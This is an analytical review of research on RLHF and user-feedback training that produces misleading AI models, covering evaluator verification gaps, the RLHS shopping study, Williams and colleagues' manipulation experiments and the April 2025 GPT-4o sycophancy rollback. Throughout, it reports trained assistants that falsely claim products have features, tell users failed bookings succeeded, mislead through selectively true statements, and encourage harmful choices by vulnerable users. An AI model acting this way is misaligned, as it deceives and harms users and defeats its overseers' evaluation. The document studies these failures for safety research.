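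The reply also weakens the authors' position. It calls the experiment a "model organism", meaning a model built to exhibit a fault so that researchers can study it, and describes the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. The paper presented the work differently. Its abstract, which Wen and colleagues kept in the version published at ICLR 2025, refers to a "standard RLHF pipeline", and its introduction contrasts the study with others that use "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". If the researchers withheld the passage on purpose, their study is closer to those others than the paper suggests.

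The critics' classification also has a problem, because they regard the missing passages as bugs, and nobody intends a bug. If a model becomes misleading because of an unnoticed mistake in its training code, its sophistry is clearly unintended in the everyday sense. The critics have shown that the pipeline was unusual. The paper's term "unintended" covers two separate questions, whether the developers wanted a misleading model and whether other developers would train in the same way.

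Wen and colleagues accept in their reply that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line in different places. For a developer who wants to know what to expect from RLHF, how closely the experiment resembles real training matters more than where that line is drawn. On that question, the critics have the better argument about the reading task, because its reward model lacked the one document that could show whether an answer was right. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies of misalignment that describe models in human terms need stronger evidence to support critical safety decisions.

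The bugs also show how a developer could produce a misleading model by accident. The critics believe that people running a commercial pipeline would regard such faults as major bugs, and a routine count of the model's answers would have revealed the preference for B. But a developer who relied on human approval would have seen approval rise by 9.4 points under the general reward and might have concluded that training had worked. Even Wen and colleagues, who were looking for misleading behaviour and had the correct answers, did not notice that their starting model gave the same letter almost nine times out of ten.

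## Training on users' ratings, and whether the model knows it is wrong

In their ICLR Blogposts critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that incentives to mislead people have already arisen in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Their doubts are about feedback from paid annotators, which they consider importantly different. Carroll had previously studied user feedback as joint first author of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

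### What a user's rating records

Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators whether an answer was correct and paid them more for a right verdict. The evaluators had no reason to prefer one answer over the other. A user who clicks a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is instead reporting that the conversation was satisfactory. Nobody has asked the user to check the answer, and often the user can't, since people tend to ask about things they don't know. The user may also have hoped for a particular answer, and usually gives the rating before acting on the advice. A sincere and accurate report of satisfaction can therefore contain very little information about correctness.

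Companies have good reasons to use these ratings anyway. Williams and colleagues point out that the ratings cost nothing to collect, keep arriving after a product's release, and reflect the business goal of satisfying customers. They may also help a model adapt its style to individual people.

Users and evaluators differ only in degree. The Chatbot Arena visitors whose votes trained the general reward model in the reading experiment are more like users than like the evaluators who later judged the model's answers.

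### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy its customers

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when users rate a chatbot before they see the consequences. In the main setting, a customer wants to buy a product, such as a television, that must have one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The shop offers three options. The chatbot can see a table of eight features for each option, with some left unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot.

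The researchers scored each purchase by its true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

A customer who buys the cheapest suitable television therefore scores 1, and one who pays twice as much as necessary scores 0.5.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, simulated the customer, so no people took part in the training. Given conversations with two shops' chatbots, it chose the shop whose service it rated more satisfactory. The researchers collected 10,000 such choices and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained some versions with a reward model and PPO, and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons.

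As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but their utility fell, and by the end most of them had bought the wrong thing. With PPO, Llama-2-7B reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility dropped to −0.71. With DPO, the figures were 0.95 and −0.51.

In one published conversation, a customer who needs 8K resolution is choosing from a table of three options. Options A and C have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the table doesn't give its resolution. The chatbot correctly says that A and C have 8K, then recommends B as the cheapest and claims that it has 8K too. The customer buys B.

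Liang and colleagues trained other versions on feedback that came later, a method they call hindsight simulation. The simulated customer decided what to buy, learned whether the product met the requirement, and then compared the two shops. With this method, average utility for Llama-2-7B rose to 0.18 under both training methods. In the television example, the chatbot trained this way recommended option C.

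### What 200 people made of the two assistants

The researchers then recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person did one of ten shopping tasks with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, read replies the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

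| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Leaving without buying scores zero, so people who used the first assistant would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Differences this large in utility and in the second rating would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each).

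The first ratings, given at the end of the conversation, differed by only 0.05 between the two assistants. With about 100 people per assistant, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so a company that looked only at these ratings could not have told the assistants apart. Satisfaction had no detectable correlation with utility among users of the first assistant (p = 0.47), but it did among users of the second (p = 0.0005).

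In the study with people, nobody used the model as it was before either kind of training, so the study shows only that immediate feedback produced a worse assistant than later feedback did. The evidence that immediate feedback made the assistant worse than it had been comes from the simulations. The study also cannot show whether training made the assistant more convincing to people, which Wen and colleagues measured with the false positive rate.

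Performance outside the shop fell modestly after training on immediate feedback. Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Its average on a set of hallucination tests from another benchmark, TrustLLM, fell from 0.44 to 0.43.

### Why later feedback removes the incentive

Customers who rate the service at the end of the conversation are rating how good they expect the television to be. They expect it to have 8K resolution because the chatbot told them so. The chatbot can raise its rating by finding a better television or by raising the customer's expectations of a worse one, and it can always do the second. After the purchase, only finding a better television still works, because a false claim doesn't change what the television can do.

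The outcome can be simulated, as long as the chatbot's words cannot influence the simulation. In Liang and colleagues' method, a language model simulates what happens after the decision. The sales conversation has to stay out of that model's prompt, because a confident false claim might affect the simulation. The simulation will still contain mistakes, but they will be the same whatever the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The researchers tested this by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training in place of the much larger model. Utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

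They also prove a bound on how wrong later feedback can be. Suppose an evaluator sees the consequences for N steps, and each further step counts for γ times as much as the one before. What the evaluator has not yet seen can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst reward in a single step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 9 for an evaluator who sees nothing beyond the starting point, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99 it is still about 60 after 50 steps. Later feedback is therefore a good remedy for a purchase that disappoints within a week, and a much weaker one for advice about a pension.

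Training with hindsight also corrects only the mistakes that the outcome reveals. In another published example, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The model trained with hindsight names option A, at $950, as the only suitable one, although option B also has adjustable racks and costs $770. The customer is content because the purchase meets the requirement, and never learns of the loss reflected in the utility score of 0.81. People who bought nothing in the human study also received no further information, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would not have been penalized. The researchers trained another version whose simulated customers received all the information, which would expose such mistakes, but real customers seldom have that much information.

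### What simulated raters leave open

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people by asking 30 participants about each of ten scenarios from the training set. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging but don't give a precise estimate, since a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about one time in twenty. The majority's choice also doesn't show how many participants disagreed.

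People seem to be harder to please than simulated customers. Llama-2-7B's simulated customers gave ratings equivalent to about 4.9 out of 5, while the human participants gave 3.74. The assistants were different models, so this is only a rough comparison. If real customers are warier, training on their ratings would reward false claims less, but it would still reward them to some extent, because participants who used the assistant did buy unsuitable products.

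Customers in the experiment couldn't check what the chatbot told them. The instructions for the simulated ratings reserve the lowest score for a chatbot that "provided misleading or incorrect information" and the highest for clear and accurate help, but this couldn't protect customers who had no way to tell which they had received. A real shopper could look up the television's specifications, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would reduce the effect.

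### Users whom a model can influence

About two months before the shopping study, Williams and colleagues published a study of a wider range of conversations. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it further in rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, also played by language models, and they gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) then used these ratings to update the model. KTO needs only a rating of each reply, not a comparison between two replies, so it suits the data that companies get from their users.

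The researchers wrote four kinds of conversation:

- A user asks for help with a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and likes to hear encouragement.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and is happier afterwards if they do.
- A user asks a slanted political question and likes replies that share the slant.

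Before training, the model behaved well except in some cases of the third kind. Within a few rounds, it learned to do harm in all four kinds. The booking conversations are the closest to convincing wrong answers. The model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, to carry on as if no error had occurred, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation, an assistant that hides error messages, has the same structure.

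Unsurprisingly, a model learns to encourage users who reward encouragement. The researchers accept that such users may be rare, so they reran the therapy conversations with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognize those users and gave them harmful replies, while behaving properly with the rest.

The formula for the best possible policy in the earlier worked example suggests why a small minority of users is enough. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt shows what kind of user is asking, the reward from the other 98% doesn't affect the best reply to that user. The size of the minority affects how quickly the model learns the strategy, but not whether the strategy increases reward. A small minority also makes the fault harder to notice, because harmful replies to 2% of users can change an average over all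 users by at most two percentage points.

The researchers made these users easy to recognize by prompting for background information that included a trait implying the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom say this about themselves, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversation may have plenty of evidence of it. The researchers also chose how the users would give feedback, and they call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. Their results show how training on exploitable ratings affects a model, but not how many such ratings real users give.

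Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

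### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About six months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own mistake.

The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

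OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model.

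The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This plan resembles Liang and colleagues' remedy but uses real outcomes instead of simulated ones, so it depends on users finding out when the model was wrong.

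The critics of the reading experiment cite training on users' feedback as the cause of such failures in practice. OpenAI is more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that each change "may have played a part". It has not published a comparison with a version of the update that left out the thumbs-up signal. The episode shows that a model can become worse in a way that users' approval doesn't reveal, and that a company can miss this even with many other tests. It doesn't show that GPT-4o's wrong answers became more convincing, because nobody measured that and OpenAI reported nothing about correctness.

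The trial with users failed for a reason that applies to more than sycophancy. If a company trains a model on thumbs-up clicks and then tests it by counting them, the test will miss the same faults as the training. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently, and the company has since said that it will block releases based on such judgments even when users' feedback looks good.

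### Lying, indifference and honest error

If a chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, its statement is false, but that alone doesn't make it a lie. A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false in order to mislead. Someone who believes the false statement has made an honest error. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but a speaker may also say whatever creates the right impression without caring whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit in his essay *On Bullshit*.

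Several writers have argued that Frankfurt's idea fits language models best. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and a confident tone, none of which contains any information about truth. On this account, indifference to truth is built into the reward and doesn't require the model to have beliefs or intentions. This is a helpful way to think about the reading experiment, where the reward model was never given the passage, but it goes too far as a description of RLHF in general. Evaluators who can check an answer prefer correct ones, at least somewhat, and OpenAI lists correctness among the things it considers when choosing its reward signals.

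The difference affects what a developer can do about false answers. Better information will correct errors caused by missing or wrong information. It won't help when the model already has the information and doesn't use it in its answers, though a developer may then be able to extract it some other way.

### Comparing a model's beliefs with its claims

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to settle this question by testing shopping assistants from the hindsight study. For the cheapest of the three products in each scenario, they varied whether the assistant's information listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. A second language model then recorded what the assistant claimed in its reply. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

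| Information given to the assistant | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

These figures make it unlikely that most of the false claims were honest mistakes. The assistant was given the facts, and before training, Llama-3-8B made a false positive claim in only 11.8% of cases where the product lacked the feature, using the same kind of information. Training on 10,000 comparisons between shops is unlikely to have removed its ability to interpret a product description, though this should be tested directly.

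To measure the assistant's internal belief, the researchers asked it a separate yes-or-no question about whether the product had the feature, and used the probability it gave to "yes". After training, the assistant made positive claims more often, even when this probability was low. The researchers interpreted this as the assistant becoming less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

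They summarized the relation in a number called the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the belief, a probability from 0 to 1, and the claim, which counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If claims follow beliefs exactly, r is 1 and the index is 0. If claims have no relation to beliefs, r is 0 and the index is 1. A speaker who always asserts the opposite of what they believe has a correlation of −1, so the index is again 0, and the researchers read that as lying. After training, the index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

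The rise in the index shows that claims became less dependent on beliefs, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from lying. Few liars say the opposite of what they believe every time. A dishonest salesman who knows his stock will say yes whether or not a product has the feature a customer asks about, telling the truth in some cases and lying in others. His claims have little relation to his beliefs, so the index classes him as indifferent.

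The published figures can be used to estimate the index for a hypothetical assistant that knows the truth in every case and makes positive claims as often as Llama-3-8B did. If we leave out the unspecified features and assume that the other two situations are equally common, the correlation between the assistant's beliefs and claims would fall from 0.76 before training to 0.40 after, and the index would rise from 0.24 to 0.60. That increase of 0.36 is larger than the one the researchers measured, even though this assistant is aware of every falsehood. The measured rise is therefore compatible with selective lying.

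The table offers some evidence that the assistant was not completely indifferent to the facts. An assistant that ignored them would make positive claims equally often in all three situations. After training, Llama-3-8B still made them 97.8% of the time when the product had the feature and 67.9% of the time when it lacked it. The link between the information and the claim became much weaker but did not disappear. Another measure in the paper, Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

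The forced yes-or-no question is another weak point. When the information doesn't mention the feature, the right answer is "unknown", which the question doesn't allow. The probability of "yes" may then reflect a guess about what televisions at that price usually have, or a habit of answering yes. Training made the largest difference in these cases. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

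The index is even harder to interpret for other models. The researchers report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a new set of scenarios, which would make both almost entirely indifferent to truth. But every scenario had a known drawback, such as a fund with high risks, and the researchers asked whether the model believed in the drawback and whether it disclosed it. If a model believes in the drawback nearly every time, its belief barely varies, so the correlation between belief and disclosure is not very informative. The reported correlations, −0.48 and −0.13, also don't fit the formula. They would fit if each were a tenth as large, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

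### Misleading without a false statement

Some of the trained assistant's replies fall outside the classification because they contain nothing false. In one example, a customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. Options A and C had one, and the information didn't specify option B's filter. Before training, the assistant said that A and C had the filter and that C was cheaper. After training, it recommended option B as the cheapest "that may meet your requirement" and praised its price and bagless design. It mentioned C as another great option but didn't say that C definitely had the filter.

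Philosophers call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. It resembles the selective quotation that Wen and colleagues found in their model's arguments. Liang and colleagues had a language model label the replies and found that training made paltering much more common in the shop. They then estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the customer's utility, holding the others fixed. After training, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unsupported claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. The labels are somewhat uncertain. When groups of ten people judged the same replies, they agreed on paltering only slightly more often than chance, and the language model matched their majority verdict in 70% of cases.

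A test that compares an assistant's beliefs with its claims will miss much of this misleading behavior, because the assistant may believe everything it says and still mislead users by leaving things out.

Asking a model to explain itself is no more reliable. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a scratchpad, hidden from the user, to reason in before replying. Some of the reasoning looked like a plan to manipulate the user, but more often it justified the harmful reply as the right thing to do. Training had not included scratchpad reasoning, so it had not rewarded these justifications directly. If the scratchpad reflects how the model reached its reply, the model is closer to being honestly mistaken than to lying. But the model may instead write the justification to fit a reply that training has already made likely, in which case the scratchpad reveals little about what the model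 believes.

In the shop experiment, a developer could use a simpler check and compare the model's claims in the sales conversation with its answer to a direct question about the product. The two often differed, so the comparison would expose many of the false claims without the developer having to work out what the model believes. It would have exposed far fewer in the reading experiment, where the model had usually not seen the part of the story needed to answer the question.

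## What evaluators can check, and how training on their approval changes it

The verification gap is the difference between what is true of an output and what an evaluator can establish about it. It depends on the task and on the evaluator's skill, time and materials. A teacher with three minutes to check an answer about a long story may miss an error that they would probably find in an hour.

Even when evaluators can't check much of an answer, they would approve few wrong answers if they approved only what they had confirmed, but they would also reject many right ones. False approvals happen when evaluators judge what they can't check by how the answer looks.

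Evaluators approve some wrong answers even before reinforcement learning begins, and training can increase the share. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, they approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Roughly, the 41% reflects the long passage, short time limit and tempting wrong option, and training added the other 24 points. This division is imprecise because the starting model's own arguments may account for some of the 41%. If the training setup inflated the effects, as the critics at ICLR Blogposts believe, ordinary training would add less.

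The share of wrong answers that evaluators approve before training also affects how much training can increase it. If the reward follows what evaluators can detect, training removes the errors they can detect and leaves the ones they can't. If evaluators could check everything, no errors would remain. But if they already approve 90% of wrong answers, training can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points, so it doesn't always have the largest effect where evaluators miss the most errors.

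### Approving more and discriminating less

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a person's readiness to say yes from their ability to tell two things apart. Suppose evaluators approve 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If all answers become more convincing, evaluators might approve 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which still favours right answers by 20 points. If only the wrong answers become more convincing, evaluators might approve 60% of both. The false positive rate would be the same 60%, but their verdicts would no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

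The false positive rate that Wen and colleagues report covers only questions that both models got wrong. Without right answers for comparison, it can't show which change took place. It also can't be combined with the approval rate, which covers a wider set of questions. Under the general reward, the false positive rate rose by 23.5 points. If that increase held for all wrong answers, about half of the outputs, it would add nearly 12 points to approval. Approval rose by only 9.4 points, so right answers would seem to have lost approval. The approval, correctness and error rates, which all come from the same set of questions, together show no such loss.

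The error rate can separate the two changes. If approval rises by the same amount for right and wrong answers, and correctness stays the same, then

change in errors = rise in approval × (share of wrong outputs − share of right outputs)

If evaluators were readier to approve outputs, their error rate would stay almost the same in the reading task, where about half of the outputs were right, and rise a little in the programming task, where about 35% were right.

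| Experiment | Rise in approval | Rise in errors from readiness alone | Actual rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | about 0 | 15.6 points |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | about 0 | 7.4 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | about 4 points | 14.4 points |

The published figures thus mainly suggest that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under the general reward, they approved right answers about 18 points more often than wrong ones before training, and about 4 points more often afterward. This result is the least certain of the three, because the 7.4-point rise in the error rate is less than twice its standard error if the verdicts are treated as independent.

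The evaluators had not become less skilled, so right and wrong answers must have become harder to tell apart. A stricter standard would not solve this, because when right and wrong answers look alike, it rejects both. It would help if all answers merely looked better, since evaluators could then demand more before approving and return to roughly their old mix of mistakes.

### Why a cue stops being informative

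A cue helps an evaluator only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that 70% of the right answers contain a relevant quotation, compared with 30% of the wrong ones. An evaluator who approves answers with a quotation and rejects the rest will be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If training then rewards quotations until almost every answer has one, and half the answers are still right, the same evaluator will be wrong about half the time.

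| | Right answers with a quotation | Wrong answers with a quotation | Chance that an answer with a quotation is right | Error rate of an evaluator who relies on quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| After training | 95% | 90% | 51% | 47.5% |

The evaluator still uses the same rule, but now approves 92.5% of answers instead of 50%, and the rule barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Warning the evaluator would help only a little. Someone who knew the new percentages would be less confident, but checking for a quotation would still leave them wrong at least 47.5% of the time. To do better, they would need other evidence, such as the source of the quotation.

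Training can make a cue less informative, especially if the cue is easy to produce in a wrong answer. A model can easily state a wrong answer in a confident tone. Adding invented details is nearly as easy, unless someone looks them up. A quotation stays at least somewhat informative if evaluators check that it is genuine.

Tidy code could likewise lose its value as a sign of correctness if people rewarded programs for how they looked. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, passing a few small tests lost that value.

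### What lay raters reward and what they miss

In an early test of how a confident tone affects evaluators, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the answers for errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

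Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

In a separate part of the study, one group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and another marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to such scores would learn only a weak penalty for factual errors. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, although better answers may sound more assertive.

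Weaker evidence suggests that training on this preference makes models more assertive. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models. But the models differed in many ways besides RLHF, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Lay raters can also overlook a feature without rewarding it. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), that feature was endorsement, meaning agreement with a distressed user's view of what went wrong or who was to blame. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to Reddit posts as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role. When replying as a friend, the model endorsed the user's view more and offered fewer alternative ways of seeing the situation than when replying as a therapist.

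Two clinically trained annotators and 94 lay adults then judged samples of the replies. By majority vote, the lay raters detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had marked. They rarely reported endorsement where both annotators saw none. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, close enough to pass the study's equivalence test.

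A reward based on those helpfulness ratings would not push a model towards endorsement, but it would do little to stop it from increasing for other reasons. The result is limited because 18 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate from 42% to 75%, and the two annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement. Endorsement also isn't always an error, since agreeing with a user who has been treated unfairly may be the right response.

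In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated AI answers that physicians had labelled as high or low in accuracy, along with answers by doctors. Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They preferred the high-accuracy AI answers, which suggests that their ratings were somewhat related to accuracy.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of how AI explanations affect people's own diagnoses. Explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures use the same scale, explanations help laypeople on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

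Lay and expert judgements sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated AI answers above those written by licensed therapists. The ratings covered qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect, which any reader can judge from the text. Experts probably have a larger advantage when judging an answer takes knowledge that isn't in the text.

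*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) is consistent with this. Participants' ratings of how easily and confidently they could follow the advice did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and other answers. But experts considered only 22 answers perfect, so the study could have missed a real difference, and advice can be easy to follow without being good.

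These comparisons of lay and expert raters describe the gap before a model is trained on lay approval. None measured the same model before and after such training, so they can't show how much it would add to the gap.

### Who counts as a non-expert

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced readers and programmers. They counted as non-experts only because they could not reliably judge correctness in the time they had. With an hour per question, many of the readers would probably have counted as experts.

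Skill and materials also help only when people use them. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten specialists who tested a system for answering scholarly questions. When the system gave full citations, only one specialist checked them without first having a reason for suspicion, so most were in much the same position as lay readers when it came to those citations. Others found wrong citations by accident.

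Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not vary their evaluators' skill, so their results don't show that lay users would be misled more than the people in the study. Lay users have less knowledge to test a claim with, so the gap between what they approve and what is correct is probably wider before training. Training might still widen that gap less for them, if they already accept most wrong answers or don't notice the improved reasoning that persuaded experienced readers. Lay users may also have more than three minutes and be able to look things up.

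The general reward in the reading task shows that an effect can carry over from one group to another, because some of what appealed to anonymous website visitors must also have persuaded evaluators who were better placed to check. Specialists with ample time might have resisted it, as the physicians resisted bad advice, but nobody has tested whether they would with the trained models.

### Judgements that change with the way people are asked

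RLHF also assumes that a recorded choice reflects the evaluator's actual preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from research on "choice blindness". Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials. One participant chose a response about how Lucifer came to be called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

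The experiment shows that people can readily justify a response they did not choose, so their written reasons are weak evidence that they checked it. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary annotation system would already have recorded the original preference. Participants may also have forgotten the wording of the response they chose or trusted the page to display it correctly.

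*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things a label can record. An annotator may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, or form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Annotators may also understand a word such as "helpful" differently. A genuine preference should stay the same over time and when the question is reworded.

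When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, whereas the answers in Wen and colleagues' tasks were right or wrong regardless of anyone's preferences. Even so, an evaluator who can't establish the facts may form a judgement on the spot in much the same way, based on the features that stand out, and training can change which features stand out.

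Random inconsistency does a different kind of harm by making the labels less informative about quality. Wu trained reward models on preference data after reversing some of the labels at random. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between an answer's score and its length grew from 0.16 to 0.39. With half reversed, the labels contained no information about which answer people had preferred. Inconsistent judgements may therefore increase the influence of surface features such as length on the reward, even when the evaluators had no preference for those features.

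### Why developers may not notice

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts people's choices it has not seen. If those people share a weakness, a reward model that copies the weakness will score better on the test. The test can also miss damage from random errors. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. In the larger of the two reward models, about a third of the labels had to be wrong before the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved.

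A rising training reward is even weaker evidence of progress. Wu used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones under a reward model trained on the original labels. Their scores from the corrupted reward model still rose as Wu chose from more answers. This happens with any score, even a meaningless one, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

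Wen and colleagues warn that developers may not detect sophistry by reading a sample of outputs, since the arguments that mislead evaluators can mislead developers too. Developers can spend longer on each answer than a hurried evaluator can, and they can look for patterns across thousands of answers. But they lose these advantages if they read quickly and ask only whether an answer seems good.

### Longer tasks and a fixed checking budget

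The gap also widens when models take on longer tasks and the time for checking stays the same. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 20 claims, and one false claim is enough to ruin a result. The reviewer can check every claim in a 20-claim answer. If a 200-claim report contains one false claim, checking 20 claims at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. With ten false claims, the chance of finding at least one is about two in three. If a model learns to avoid nine of those ten errors, its report is still ruined but is much more likely to pass.

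Real reviewers don't choose claims at random, and some flaws are visible without checking the details. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) illustrates both how much work checking takes and the limits of this calculation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

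The reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days, so they could study only two papers. They doubt that someone who spent only a few hours on a review, and did not care much about the question, could tell if a finding was correct, new and useful. Even specialists can struggle to judge such work. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. An expert agreed with an AI judge 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other less often than that.

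The rejected papers were not examples of sophistry. The original authors who reviewed them found the writing dense and obscure, and were confident in their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents had abandoned more marketable claims in favour of negative results. The worst faults were poorly chosen data and conclusions that went far beyond the experiments. An expert could recognize both without repeating the work. More persuasive writing might have hidden such faults from a less knowledgeable reviewer, but the study did not test that.

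The agents also used an AI reviewer to assess their drafts. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether it was recognizing poor work or would have rejected anything, because neither paper was good enough to accept.

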